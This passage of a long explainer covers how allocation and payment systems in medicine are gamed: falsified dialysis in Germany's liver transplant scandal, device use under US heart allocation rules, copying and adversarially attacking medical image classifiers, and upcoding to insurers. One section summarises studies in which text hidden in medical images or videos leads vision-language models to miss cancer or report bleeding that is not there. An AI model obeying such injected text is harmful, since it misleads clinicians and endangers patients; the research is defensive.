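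Hospitals other than Göttingen's were also implicated. The university hospital in Leipzig had wrongly registered 38 people as dialysis patients between 2010 and 2012, Medical Xpress (2013) reports, and the hospital couldn't rule out that money had changed hands. Münster's hospital denied the accusations against it. The dispute was partly over what counted as dialysis, and the hospital commissioned a legal opinion, available from the University of Münster, on whether it had been entitled to report a combined liver and kidney treatment that way.

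Deutscher Bundestag's *Überprüfung der Transplantationszentren in Deutschland durch die Prüfungskommission* (2014), a government answer to questions from members of parliament, explains how auditors checked all 24 German liver programmes. German hospitals transplanted 2,303 livers from dead donors in 2010 and 2011, and the auditors checked the files of 1,180 recipients. Eurotransplant's data marked patients reported as needing dialysis despite a normal creatinine, where a false report would raise the score most, and changes in blood values that moved a score by more than five points. Dialysis lowers creatinine, so a normal value alone did not show that a report was false, and the auditors looked for dialysis records and bills. If the dialysis had taken place, they checked whether the patient had needed it, and they counted unneeded dialysis as a violation.

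The auditors found signs of systematic and deliberate misreporting at four centres, which DRZE's *Inspections in German Transplantation Centers* names as Göttingen, Leipzig, Münster and the Rechts der Isar hospital in Munich. BRF reports smaller violations at 15 of the 24 centres. The checks had weaknesses, since all 18 auditors were volunteers and visits averaged about six hours. The members of parliament complained that in Berlin, which had 195 liver transplants in the period, the auditors looked at 10% of cases and left after five and a half hours.

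Auditors later found a wider range of methods in heart and lung programmes. *Manipulationen in der Transplantationsmedizin* (Verrel, 2020) summarises a doctoral study of the audit reports on 61 liver, heart and lung programmes, covering 2,153 transplants, mostly from 2010 to 2012. Auditors judged that 23% of the programmes and almost 19% of the cases involved systematic violations. The share of cases probably overstates the national rate, because at least the liver auditors reviewed more files wherever they had already found problems.

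Heart programmes mostly misreported the dose and duration of drugs that strengthen the heartbeat, because these could qualify a patient for high-urgency status. Lung programmes could make patients look sicker by testing blood from a vein, which carries less oxygen than blood from an artery, or by testing them without their usual oxygen supply. Auditors also found original records that someone had blacked out or altered.

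One heart centre did give the drugs, but at intervals instead of continuously, and it did not disclose this. The centre defended intermittent dosing as modern treatment, but the intervals exactly matched the deadlines for renewing high-urgency status.

### Why the surgeon went free

Prosecutors charged the Göttingen surgeon with eleven counts of attempted manslaughter, arguing that the patients he had pushed down the list might have died for lack of a liver. They also charged him with three counts of causing death through medically unnecessary transplants. The regional court acquitted him on all counts in May 2015. The prosecutors appealed on eight of the attempted manslaughter counts, and the Federal Court of Justice (BGH) rejected the appeal in June 2017.

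Two of the eight counts had little to do with the score. The surgeon had put two women with alcohol-related cirrhosis on the list before they had completed six months of abstinence, which the German Medical Association's guidelines then required without exception. Both would have died within days without a transplant. The court held that breaking this guideline couldn't amount to attempted manslaughter, because parliament had never defined such an offence clearly enough. It also held that no medical evidence justified a strict six-month exclusion.

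The other six counts, which concerned the invented dialysis, depended on intent. Because a patient who loses a place in the queue and then dies has died of liver disease, the court asked whether the surgeon believed that this patient would almost certainly have lived longer with the liver. It concluded that he could not have believed this, because between 5% and 10% of patients die during or just after a liver transplant and he could not know whether the organ would have suited the other patient. The court also accepted that he had reason to expect further offers for patients with high scores. In five of the six cases, the first patient passed over later had a successful transplant. In the sixth, that patient died without a transplant after nine offers.

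Verrel considers the reasoning on intent far from convincing. It sets a standard that prosecutors could hardly ever meet. If a surgical risk of 5% to 10% rules out near-certainty, no doctor who falsifies a liver patient's score will have the required belief, however many patients the practice pushes down the list.

The judges pointed out, however, that parliament had later created a specific offence. Since 2013, a doctor who deliberately misreports a patient's condition to favour that patient on the waiting list faces up to two years in prison. Prosecutors don't have to show what happened to anyone else in the queue. After the scandal, hospitals also introduced transplant conferences involving several specialties, and a new office began accepting anonymous reports. Auditors now visit each programme every three years, whether or not they suspect wrongdoing. In 2017 the German Medical Association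 added an exception to its alcohol rule.

The auditors found no systematic violations in transplants from 2016 to 2018. Verrel credits the audits and is probably right, but he served on the audit commission for years, and hospitals had also had time to learn what its members check.

After the scandal, the number of donated organs fell by almost 13% in 2012, or more than 500 organs, to 3,917, the lowest in a decade, according to Associated Press' *Organ donations fall in Germany after scandal* (2013). Ritschl's *Organ shortage, patient survival and waiting list mortality* puts the donation rate at around 14 donors per million inhabitants from 2006 to 2011 and 10.4 in 2015. Nobody can say how much of this decline the scandal caused, since there is no way to observe what donations would have been without it, and a drop that lasts for years may have other causes as well. But if the scandal caused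 even a small part of the decline, the loss of trust deprived patients of more livers, hearts and kidneys than the six false reports had, and it reduced the total supply of organs rather than diverting them from one patient to another.

### Treatments that raise a patient's priority

American doctors can move a patient up the heart transplant list through their choice of treatment, without falsifying anything. On October 18, 2018, the US replaced its three priority levels for adults with six. *Outcomes of extracorporeal membrane oxygenation following the 2018 adult heart allocation policy* explains that the new levels depend heavily on the type and duration of mechanical support a patient receives. Patients gained priority if they were on ECMO, a machine that oxygenates and pumps blood outside the body, or a balloon pump, which inflates and deflates in the aorta with each heartbeat to ease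 the heart's work. Stable patients who could live at home with an implanted pump lost priority.

Status 2, the second-highest level, is open to patients who have a balloon pump and meet strict criteria for blood flow and pressure. A doctor whose patient is coping on drugs alone now has to consider that the patient will wait behind others who have the device. This resembles the game Hardt and colleagues described, in which people who know the rule take on a burden to change their input, except that here the burden includes an invasive procedure.

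Balloon pumps became far more common. *Survival trends in heart transplant patients supported on ECMO and IABP* used the national transplant registry from 2013 to 2021 and found that the odds of a patient having one at transplant were 5.36 times as high after the change as before. ECMO use at transplant went from 1.4% of patients to 5.8%. *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival* compared high-urgency candidates who were not on ECMO, using listings from July 2014 to July 2018 and from January 2019 to January 2023:

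| High-urgency candidates without ECMO | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Balloon pump | 12% | 42% |
| Drugs to strengthen the heartbeat | 39% | 47% |
| Time on the waiting list | 71 days | 19 days |
| Deaths on the waiting list | 19% | 7% |
| Alive three years after transplant | 86% | 85% |

One explanation is that the later patients were sicker and needed more support. The fall in deaths is only weak evidence against this, because the later patients spent about a quarter as long on the list. Dividing deaths by days gives 0.27 percentage points per day before the change and 0.37 after it, a crude calculation that if anything suggests the later patients were sicker. The two groups also aren't strictly comparable, because the policy redefined high urgency partly by whether a patient has a balloon pump. The new definition therefore explains some of the increase in the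 share of high-urgency patients with pumps.

The timing is harder to explain by patients being sicker. In the registry, use of both devices rose only slightly until 2018 and then abruptly, and there is no obvious reason why American heart patients would have become so much sicker in the months when the rules changed. *Bridging Over Troubled Waters*, a review, reports a rise of more than 300% in the use of balloon pumps before transplant and mentions the suggestion that doctors' preferences were responsible. It also says that doctors find the pump easy to use and that some patients can walk and exercise while they wait, which are more innocent reasons for choosing it over other devices.

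Patients with rarer heart diseases provide a better test. *Impact of the new heart allocation policy* looked at people with restrictive or hypertrophic heart muscle disease or congenital heart disease. Many of them don't generally benefit from these devices, so the policy created exceptions for them. Their characteristics at listing were much the same before and after 2018. Most entered the list at Status 4 but tended to be at Status 2 by transplant, apparently because doctors gave them balloon pumps instead of using the exceptions.

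A hospital can also move a patient up the list by requesting an exception, arguing to a regional board that the patient is as urgent as others in a higher status despite not meeting the standard criteria. *High Rate of Transplantation Prior to Review of Status Exception Requests* reports that exceptions now account for about 30% to 40% of listings, although the 2018 policy was meant to make them rarer. Boards approve more than 95% of requests and review them retrospectively, so a patient may already have a new heart when the board considers the case. Patients with exceptions die on the waiting list significantly less often than patients who meet the standard criteria, which suggests that many of them were less urgent than their status implied.

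Together, the studies are strong evidence that the policy changed how doctors treat patients. They can't identify which patients received a pump solely to improve their place on the list, because a registry records the treatment but not the doctor's reason for it. The policy may also have drawn attention to balloon pumps and convinced some doctors that they should have been using them all along.

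### Passing over the list

False dialysis reports and unneeded balloon pumps change a patient's rank on the waiting list. The US dispute of 2025 and 2026 over organs allocated out of sequence concerns cases where the rank is ignored. An organ procurement organisation, which recovers organs from donors and offers them to hospitals, passes over the patients at the top of the list and offers the organ to someone further down. This can happen even if every record is accurate and every treatment necessary.

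The usual justification is speed. About one in five donated organs in the US goes unused, mostly because nobody found a recipient in time, according to KSAT's *Arizona woman's 3-year wait for an intestine* (2026). The government also grades procurement organisations on how many organs they recover and how many of those are transplanted, and may close organisations with poor grades. An organisation therefore has its own reason to offer a doubtful organ to a hospital that will probably accept it.

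German rules openly allow something similar. After several refusals (7.4 on average at the time of the Göttingen cases), Eurotransplant offers a liver directly to hospitals, which choose the recipient. From October 2008 to October 2011, 1,187 livers were allocated this way and 2,219 by the standard list, according to the BGH. A false MELD score therefore doesn't help with about 35% of livers, but the hospital's own judgment replaces the score, and Verrel reports that hospitals applied very different criteria.

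### Whether to publish the formula

A dishonest doctor can use a public formula to work out that inventing two dialysis sessions would add 13 points to a patient's score. It is fair to ask whether authorities should publish the formula.

Keeping the formula secret would hide less than it seems to, because hospitals have to know that dialysis counts in order to report it, and any transplant surgeon would guess that a sicker patient ranks higher. Surgeons wouldn't know exactly how much a patient's rank would rise, but patients, researchers and courts would be unable to see any of the calculation. Replacing the formula with expert judgment doesn't solve the problem either, as the approval rate for heart exceptions shows.

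Outside scrutiny has also corrected unfairness in the MELD score. Women tend to have less muscle and so produce less creatinine, which means the original MELD tends to underrate how ill they are. Experts told the Göttingen court that the difference was two to three points for 65% of female liver candidates. MELD 3.0 adds 1.33 points for women and changes the weight of creatinine. *From MASLD to MELD 3.0* reports that when researchers applied the new score to patients from 2019, 8.8% of those who had died waiting moved into a higher category, most of them women. The same experts testified that different laboratories can produce scores three to five points apart for the same patient, and occasionally twelve. Patients and their lawyers could not raise these problems if they didn't know what went into the score.

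Authorities can instead publish the formula and reduce what a false entry gains. MELD 3.0 caps creatinine at 3.0, so raising it from 1.0 to the cap adds at most 12.2 points, only slightly less than the 13.3 under the old formula. ReMELD, an alternative developed for Eurotransplant, counts creatinine as 2.5 for patients on dialysis and gives it less weight, so falsely reporting dialysis for a patient with a creatinine of 1.0 adds 7.1 points. However, patients who really are on dialysis also get less credit, and if their risk of death is as high as the old formula assumed, some will wait too long.

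Germany's experience supports publishing allocation formulas. Its liver formula stayed public, yet systematic violations disappeared from the audit findings after inspectors began comparing reports with dialysis records and bills. The American heart rules are harder to audit because the patients recorded as having a balloon pump really do have one. Auditors would have to challenge a doctor's judgment that the patient needed the pump, as German inspectors did with dialysis that was genuine but unnecessary.

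## Probing medical image classifiers

The surgeon at Göttingen could calculate how much two false dialysis sessions would raise a patient's MELD score because the formula is public. Medical image classifiers, models that sort images into categories such as "melanoma" and "harmless mole", have no such formula. Someone who wants a particular answer from a classifier has to probe it or study a similar model instead.

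### Working out a hidden rule

Suppose the invented clinic keeps its threshold of 60 secret and tells applicants only yes or no. An outsider who can submit test applications starts with a score of 50 on the 100-point scale. The clinic refuses, so the threshold must be above 50, and the outsider tries 75. Each answer halves the remaining range. After trying 50, 75, 62.5, 56.25, 59.38, 60.94 and 60.16, the outsider knows that the threshold is between 59.38 and 60.16. Seven answers are enough to locate any threshold on the scale to within a point, because 100 / 2⁷ = 0.78.

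A model that returns exact probabilities reveals far more with each answer. Logistic regression, a common method in medicine, multiplies each feature of a case by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total, z, into a probability p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). An outsider can recover z from p using z = ln(p / (1 − p)), so every query yields a linear equation in the unknown weights and constant. A model with d features has d weights and one constant, so d + 1 queries are enough to find them all, provided that no equation follows from the others.

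Suppose the clinic switches to a logistic model with two features, the fitness score and the number of chronic illnesses. Three queries solve it:

| Fitness score | Chronic illnesses | Probability of approval | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 50.0% | 0 |
| 70 | 0 | 73.1% | 1 |
| 60 | 1 | 37.8% | −0.5 |

Ten extra points raise z by 1, so each point has a weight of 0.1. An illness has a weight of −0.5, and the constant is 0 − 60 × 0.1 = −6. One illness therefore cancels out five points of fitness, and the outsider can now calculate the result of any application without sending it.

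Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, used this method on logistic models that choose between two answers. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and each copy agreed with its original on every input they tested. The number of queries depends on the number of features and not on the amount of training data, so collecting more data does not make a logistic model harder to copy. The researchers also copied models that ran on Amazon's servers, for 3 to 15 cents each. Decision trees, which sort cases through a series of questions, have no such equations to solve, but the team used 1,150 queries to copy one that rated borrowers. The researchers had trained the Amazon models and the borrower model in their own accounts, so they did not copy any customer's model.

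### Fooling a copy first

Most medical image classifiers are deep neural networks, which are much harder to copy exactly than simpler models. Tramèr and colleagues needed about 5,400 queries on average to match small networks on more than 99.9% of inputs, and networks for medical images have thousands of times as many parameters.

However, someone who only wants to fool a network can use a rough copy. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) showed this in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, using a remote model that returned only a category for each input. They sent it a small set of inputs and trained a substitute model on the outputs. They then used the substitute to choose more inputs near the points where the output seemed to change, and repeated the process. The substitute had learned almost nothing from random inputs. Finally, they altered inputs until the substitute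 misclassified them, then sent them to the original model. That model, a network hosted by the company MetaMind, misclassified 84.24% of them.

*Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports misclassification rates of 96.19% for a model on Amazon's service and 88.94% for one on Google's, with only 800 queries. The alterations carry over from substitute to target because models trained for the same task tend to have similar boundaries between categories. The match can be fairly loose, as Tramèr and colleagues note that substitutes in such attacks agreed with their targets on only about 80% of inputs.

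Researchers have since copied medical models too. Raj, Swaika and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks*, copied classifiers for gallbladder cancer and COVID-19 with a limited number of queries and without the original training data. *Medical Multimodal Model Stealing Attacks via Adversarial Domain Alignment* (2025) describes a similar attack on models that write radiology reports. The attacker sends in images, collects the reports and trains a new model on them. Both studies are mainly about stealing commercial products, but a stolen copy would also let the attacker test altered images in private.

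### What slows probing down

The obvious defence is to return less information with each answer. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding probabilities to four or five decimal places didn't hinder their attack on logistic models with several categories. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attack, but it still worked far better than one that used only the predicted categories. When the probabilities were removed altogether, extraction took about 50 times as many queries for two-category logistic models (2,050 on average instead of 41) and about 100 times as many for models with more categories. The extra queries are a real obstacle, but a determined attacker could still afford them on a service that charges a fraction of a cent per query.

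Slow decisions hinder probing less when queries can be submitted together. If an insurer took a week over each claim, the search for a threshold would take seven weeks, because each query depends on the previous answer. But an outsider could instead submit 99 claims at once, one for each whole number from 1 to 99, and find the threshold to within a point after a week. The queries that solve a logistic model can also be submitted together, because none depends on another's answer.

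Cost and the risk of exposure probably matter more in medicine. A test claim needs a patient and a doctor's signature, and submitting a false one may itself be fraud. Insurers can also limit the number of queries they accept. However, these obstacles mostly affect outsiders. A large hospital group receives thousands of decisions in its ordinary business and can look for patterns in them without sending any test claims.

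### Experiments on eyes, lungs and skin

An attacker who has the model, or a good substitute, can calculate which changes to an image will have the most effect. For example, a simple model might take in 50,000 pixels with values from 0 to 1 and give each a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. The attacker shifts every pixel by 0.02, up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative. Each shift adds only 0.0002 to the model's score, z, but together they add 10, enough to raise the probability of cancer from 1% to more than 99%. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically change z by about 0.04. A classifier can therefore correctly classify a grainy photograph and still fail on an altered one that looks perfect. Deep networks are more complicated, but researchers generally trace their weakness to parts that behave in this linear way.

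Finlayson and colleagues tested such changes on three medical classifiers that they built in 2018 from public images and a standard network design. The first detected diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage caused by diabetes) in photographs of the eye, the second detected pneumothorax (collapsed lung) in chest X-rays, and the third detected melanoma in close-up photographs of skin.

The researchers tested each classifier with two kinds of alteration, a change to the whole image that people can't see and a visible patch that covers part of it. They calculated each kind once with full access to the classifier and once without any access. Without access, they calculated the alteration on a separately trained model with the same design and then applied it to the classifier. As a control, they pasted in patches from real images that the classifier had confidently assigned to the desired category.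 The table shows the share of images that each classifier got right.

| Images | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Invisible change, full access | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Invisible change, from the twin | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Calculated patch, full access | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Calculated patch, from the twin | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch from a real image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

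The classifiers had only two possible answers, so an accuracy of 0% means the attacker could reverse every correct one. Their confidence in the wrong answers averaged 100% for invisible changes made with full access, and was over 90% for those made using the twin. An operator who sent only low-confidence cases to a doctor would therefore miss most of the wrong answers.

A calculated patch works on any image, so an eye doctor could in theory attach one to the camera lens without altering any image files. Anyone who looked at the photograph would see the patch, so it is mainly a threat where no person checks the images.

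The results from the twin are the most relevant to an outsider, but the twin had the same design as its target, which a real attacker might have to guess. Finlayson and colleagues reply that most successful medical classifiers are adaptations of a few well-known networks, and that developers will probably publish their designs to satisfy reviewers. That is plausible, but they didn't test a commercial product. They also never probed the target with queries before attacking it, so limits on queries won't prevent this kind of attack if an outsider can get similar training images.

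### Newer models and hidden text

Many newer systems are vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. They can still fail on altered images. *SafeMed-R1* (Pramana, Ray and colleagues, 2025) reports that ordinary fine-tuned models answered 95% of questions about medical images correctly, but only about 25% after an attack similar to Finlayson's. The researchers also trained a model on deliberately altered images and applied a smoothing technique when it answered. That model answered 84.45% of questions correctly under attack.

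In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) altered only the background of medical images, leaving the diseased area unchanged. They calculated the changes on four publicly available models and tested the altered images on six others, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A language model scored each attack from 0 to 1, with high scores for those that produced a wrong but plausible diagnosis. The method scored 0.79 on one small open model and just under 0.5 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while three older methods scored between 0.37 and 0.40 on GPT-5. These scores aren't error rates, so they can't be compared with Finlayson's table. They suggest that alterations calculated on small public models also work on large commercial ones, though less reliably. Fainter changes kept the images closer to the originals but were less effective.

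Written instructions are a much simpler way to mislead a model that reads text. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) took images from 18 patients with confirmed cancer and added instructions to ignore the tumour. The images included scans, photographs of skin, endoscopy pictures and tissue samples. Some of the text was large and clear, and some was so small or faint that a person would probably overlook it. In other tests, they put the instruction in the written question or in an earlier image. The table shows how often the models missed the cancer, averaged over the different versions.

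| Model | Unaltered input | With an added instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The attacker needs no substitute model or calculation, and only has to know that the target reads text. Hiding the text made little difference for GPT-4o and Reka Core. For the Claude models, faint text was much less effective than clear text. Claude 3 Opus missed 14% of the cancers with faint text and 69% with clear text. But it missed 35% on unaltered images, more than with faint text, which shows how rough results from 18 patients are. Error rates on unaltered images were also too high for any of these models to diagnose cancer alone.

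Defences mostly failed. Clusmann and colleagues told the models to answer ethically, and had a second copy of each model check the first one's answer for signs of manipulation. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved significantly: the ethical instruction cut the attack's success rate against it from 64.8% to 27.8%.

All the patients in that study had cancer, so it tested only whether text could hide a disease. Someone who wants to be paid for treatment needs the model to report a disease that isn't there. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, tested both hiding and inventing findings on videos of operations. When text on the screen falsely reported bleeding, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-VL on ten clips without bleeding fell from 70% to 3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most resistant of the four models, fell from 90% to 67% and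 sometimes warned that text in the video looked inconsistent. Text that resembled an ordinary device display generally misled the models less than an obvious overlay did, but it misled GPT-o4-mini-high just as often.

An investigator who finds hidden text, however, can read the instruction and prove intent, whereas a slight change to thousands of pixels doesn't reveal its purpose. Some alterations don't look like tampering at all. The 2019 *Science* article *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, by Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, cites research in which rotating an image to a particular angle was enough to fool a classifier. A dermatologist can hold a camera at any angle, so it would be hard to prove that one was chosen to deceive.

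### Why someone would alter a scan

The *Science* article's argument about motive starts with who supplies the image. Suppose an insurer will pay to remove a mole only if its classifier finds signs of melanoma. The dermatologist takes the photograph and earns the removal fee if the classifier labels it "malignant". The dermatologist doesn't need to break into the insurer's computers, because sending in a photograph is already part of the job.

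A trial sponsor that wanted to alter tumour scans would be in the same position, since it supplies the images from before and after treatment and could change only the later ones. Finlayson and colleagues add that money may not be the only motive, because a sponsor might adjust a borderline result for a drug it believes will save lives.

The argument depends on someone accepting the algorithm's answer as final. A doctor who also examines the image will find a "malignant" verdict on an obviously harmless mole odd. But Finlayson and colleagues point out that specialists often disagree about borderline images. A cheat who alters only those images would be very hard to catch, and insurers would most want an algorithm's opinion on the same images.

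### Using another patient's image

Instead of computing an alteration, a dermatologist who wants a "malignant" verdict could submit a photograph of another patient's melanoma, which any busy practice will have on file. Finlayson and colleagues reply that retinal photographs, X-rays and skin images are often as distinctive as fingerprints. An insurer could detect a swap by comparing the new image with the patient's earlier ones, or by searching its records for the same image under another name. An altered photograph of the right patient would pass both checks because the alteration leaves the identifying features in place.

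The *Science* article presents this as a sequence in which cheats would begin by swapping images, insurers would respond with identity checks, and cheats would only then have a reason to alter images imperceptibly. This is a good reply, but it makes the danger depend on insurers adopting those checks. Even then, the first check needs an earlier image of the same part of the body, and many patients won't have one. The second check catches a borrowed image only if the insurer has a record of the patient it came from. A dermatologist with a new patient and an unused photograph of someone else's melanoma could still get past both.

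The reply works better for drug trials. A sponsor that has to submit matching images of each patient before and after treatment can't easily swap the second image, because it can be compared with the first. The reward is also large enough to pay for technical expertise, unlike the fee for a single mole removal.

When the *Science* article appeared in March 2019, Finlayson and colleagues knew of no sophisticated adversarial attack in healthcare, but they considered cruder manipulation of insurance claims extremely common. The vision-language results also come from experiments, and Clusmann and colleagues ran all of theirs in simulation. The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. German auditors could compare a reported dialysis session with its bill, but an insurer that receives a subtly altered photograph of a borderline mole has nothing to compare it with unless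 the camera stored a digital fingerprint of the original.

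## Coding and documentation written to pass insurers' algorithms

Writing down a different diagnosis takes no technical skill, unlike altering a photograph so that an insurer's classifier labels a harmless mole malignant. Doctors and hospitals can do this well without seeing the insurer's software, because every payment or refusal gives them a clue about what the software accepts.

### From a diagnosis to a payment

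American doctors and hospitals describe each case to the insurer in standard codes, one set for the patient's diagnoses and another for the services they provided. For an office visit, the doctor picks one of up to five levels, and the insurer pays more for longer or more complex visits. For a hospital stay, the insurer usually pays a fixed sum that depends on the patient's diagnosis-related group, or DRG. *Upcoding in medicare* explains that hospital coding typically relies on the discharge summary, which lists the diagnoses and procedures and describes the stay.

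Suppose an insurer pays a hospital $8,000 for each birth, multiplied by a weight of 0.7 for an ordinary birth or 0.9 for one with a complication. A mother loses more blood than usual, and the doctor notes that she is pale and tired. The coder finds no complication in that note, so the hospital receives $5,600. If the doctor writes "anaemia from acute blood loss" instead, the coder adds one diagnosis and the hospital receives $7,200 for the same care.

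If a blood test showed that the mother was anaemic, the second claim is correct, and the insurer would have underpaid the hospital on the first. If she wasn't anaemic, the second claim is upcoding, but the insurer receives the same codes in both cases.

An insurer's software checks claims against payment rules, such as whether the diagnosis justifies the procedure. It then pays, reduces or refuses the claim, or passes it to a reviewer. With prior authorization, the doctor sends in the diagnosis, symptoms and test results before treatment, and the software or a reviewer compares them with the insurer's criteria. Some criteria are a single number. In Geist (2003), *When and Why Physicians Deceive*, a Yale medical thesis based on interviews with 24 doctors, a surgeon describes health plans that covered removing a tumour in an operating room only if it measured more than 3 cm.

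### Learning what passes

A practice that sends in enough requests will learn such rules without trying. Suppose it has requested the same head scan for 40 patients. The insurer approved 8 of the 20 requests that listed dizziness as the main symptom and 18 of the 20 that listed headache. Many patients have both symptoms, so whoever fills in the forms will soon list headache first. This amounts to probing, except that every query concerns a real patient and costs the practice nothing extra.

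Insurers' staff sometimes reveal which wording will get a request approved. One doctor told Medical Economics about a 45-minute discussion that ended when the clerk said "headache" would get a CT scan approved, so they used that. In Geist's interviews, a gastroenterologist said an insurer might refuse a colonoscopy as screening but would cover one to investigate rectal bleeding. Another interviewee, a gynaecologist, described ticking a box for multiple sexual partners, with the patient's permission, to get a cervical cancer test covered, because the insurer would never check.

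### A survey of 720 doctors

*Physician manipulation of reimbursement rules for patients* (Wynia and colleagues, 2000) describes a 1998 mail survey of a random national sample of 1,124 practising physicians, of whom 720 (64%) replied. Respondents reported how often in the past year they had used any of three tactics to help patients get coverage for needed care: exaggerating the severity of a condition, changing the billing diagnosis, and reporting signs or symptoms the patient didn't have. Of those who replied, 39% had used at least one tactic "sometimes" or more often. That figure does not include doctors who answered "rarely".

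Relias Media's *Study* breaks the figure down by tactic. The most common was exaggerating severity to avoid an early hospital discharge (28%), followed by changing the diagnosis (24%) and inventing signs or symptoms (10%). These add up to 62%, so the doctors who used any of the tactics used an average of 1.6.

The true share could be lower if doctors who were angry with insurers were more likely to reply. If none of the 404 doctors who didn't reply had used the tactics, the share would fall to 25%. It could also be higher, since the survey relied on doctors to admit deception.

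Doctors who used the tactics had 3.7 times the odds of believing that "gaming the system" is necessary for high-quality care, and 2.4 times the odds of having had patients ask them to deceive an insurer. Greater worry about prosecution for fraud made no significant difference. Of those who used the tactics, 54% said they did so more often than five years earlier. *Impact of Managed Care on Physicians' Decisions to Manipulate Reimbursement Rules*, an analysis of survey data from the same number of doctors, concludes that they were responding to competing pressures from patients, insurers and workload, as well as to their own values.

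The survey covered deception for a patient's benefit, so it doesn't measure how often doctors upcode to increase their income. It is also 28 years old.

### Loyalty to the patient and honesty

The surgeon in Geist's study sometimes recorded a tumour of about 2.5 cm as 3 cm when it seemed unsafe to remove in the office. I find this hard to condemn, because the patient was at risk, the insurer's cutoff left no room for the surgeon's judgment, and the lie added half a centimetre. Other doctors in the study defended deception as the only way to keep control of medical decisions, or as a reasonable response to irrational rules. Apgar, summarising a 1999 study, reports that doctors were more willing to approve of deception in life-threatening cases than in cosmetic ones.

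The public seems to agree. Wynia told American Medical News (2005) that people were "unperturbed" by his findings and that many were glad to have someone on their side.

Geist mainly objects that deception helps patients haphazardly. The surgeon's patient gets an operating room, while a patient with an identical tumour and a more honest surgeon doesn't. The insurer never learns that its cutoff is too high, because the surgeon's records show only tumours of 3 cm or more going to the operating room. The doctor may also benefit, since patients stay with doctors who get their care covered. Other policyholders pay for the care through their premiums, and a patient may be left with a false diagnosis on record. One oncologist in the study sometimes recorded a cancer of unknown origin as lung cancer because insurers would then pay for the drug.

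Whether the surgeon's deception is excusable depends largely on whether honesty would have worked. If the surgeon could appeal and get a decision from another surgeon within a day, there would be little excuse for writing 3 cm, but if an appeal takes six weeks, the patient suffers for the doctor's honesty. The 1999 study recommended broader appeals for this reason. Better appeals would also expose bad rules, which private deception leaves hidden.

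None of this excuses upcoding for profit. Geist's doctors talked about such upcoding less often, but one described finding that the practice had probably billed some services at too high a level and deciding not to correct the past claims.

### Extra diagnoses in Medicare Advantage

The largest sums are in Medicare Advantage, where insurers gain from every diagnosis that adds to a member's risk score. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC) advises Congress on the programme. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) projects that risk scores in 2026 will be about 10% higher than those of similar patients in traditional Medicare. The government cuts all scores by 5.9% to compensate, which leaves them about 4% higher. This remaining gap costs taxpayers and beneficiaries an estimated $22 billion, down from the $40 billion projected for 2025. MedPAC credits a revised payment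 formula with reducing the effect of extra coding, and newer data also show slower growth in risk scores.

A uniform cut to risk scores favours the insurers that add the most diagnoses. Suppose two plans have equally healthy members with a true average score of 1.00. The first records no more diagnoses than traditional Medicare would, and the cut reduces its score to 0.94. The second adds enough diagnoses to reach 1.20 and ends up with 1.13. The first plan is therefore underpaid even though its coding is accurate. In practice, eight insurers had scores more than 20% above the traditional Medicare level in 2024, while 16% of members were in plans whose extra coding was smaller than the cut.

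The $22 billion is not an estimate of fraud. Some insurers submit false diagnoses, but doctors in traditional Medicare also leave out real ones because they have less reason to record them. MedPAC says the available data often can't separate these causes. The total is also disputed. A memo for the industry's Better Medicare Alliance, *MedPAC* (Buck, 2026), cites an analysis by officials at the agency that runs Medicare that puts the difference in coding at only 1.5% to 2%.

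Where coding or documentation is fraudulent, the False Claims Act lets the government recover money from anyone who knowingly submits a false claim or causes someone else to submit one. Whistleblowers who sue on the government's behalf receive a share. Bass, Berry & Sims report that five affiliates of Kaiser Permanente agreed in January 2026 to pay $556 million over allegedly unsupported diagnoses, with about $95 million going to whistleblowers. RACmonitor's *DOJ Announces $117.7 Million Settlement to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations* describes a settlement with Aetna, which allegedly failed to withdraw inaccurate codes.

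Doctors' groups can also be liable if they share in the extra payments. The Villages Health System, which serves a Florida retirement community, agreed in August to pay $541.5 million over invalid codes from 2020 to 2024. The health system received credit for reporting itself, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *The Villages Health System $541.5 Million Settlement* (2026). The settlement was one of three such agreements with healthcare providers within weeks, according to WilmerHale's *Recent DOJ Settlements Highlight False Claims Act Scrutiny of Medicare Advantage Providers* (2026).

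No court has ruled on these allegations. Investigators in such cases check whether the medical record supports each diagnosis, which MedPAC's averages can't show. The Kaiser, Aetna and Villages settlements total about $1.2 billion, less than 6% of what MedPAC estimates extra coding will cost in 2026 alone.

### Software that writes the notes

AI tools now help turn medical visits into codes. GAO's *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), from the agency that audits government spending for Congress, describes two kinds. AI scribes record the conversation between doctor and patient and draft the notes. Coding tools read the notes and suggest codes, and some newer ones assign codes without a human coder. The share of surveyed clinicians using AI for notes or coding rose from 21% in 2024 to 28% in 2026.

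Suppose a patient who has come about a sore knee mentions that her diabetes has made her feet numb. A busy doctor might write only about the knee. The scribe includes the numbness, the coding tool proposes diabetes with nerve damage, and the claim or risk score rises. The record is more accurate if she has nerve damage, but if tight shoes caused the numbness, it now includes a disease she doesn't have. The doctor is supposed to catch that error when approving the notes.

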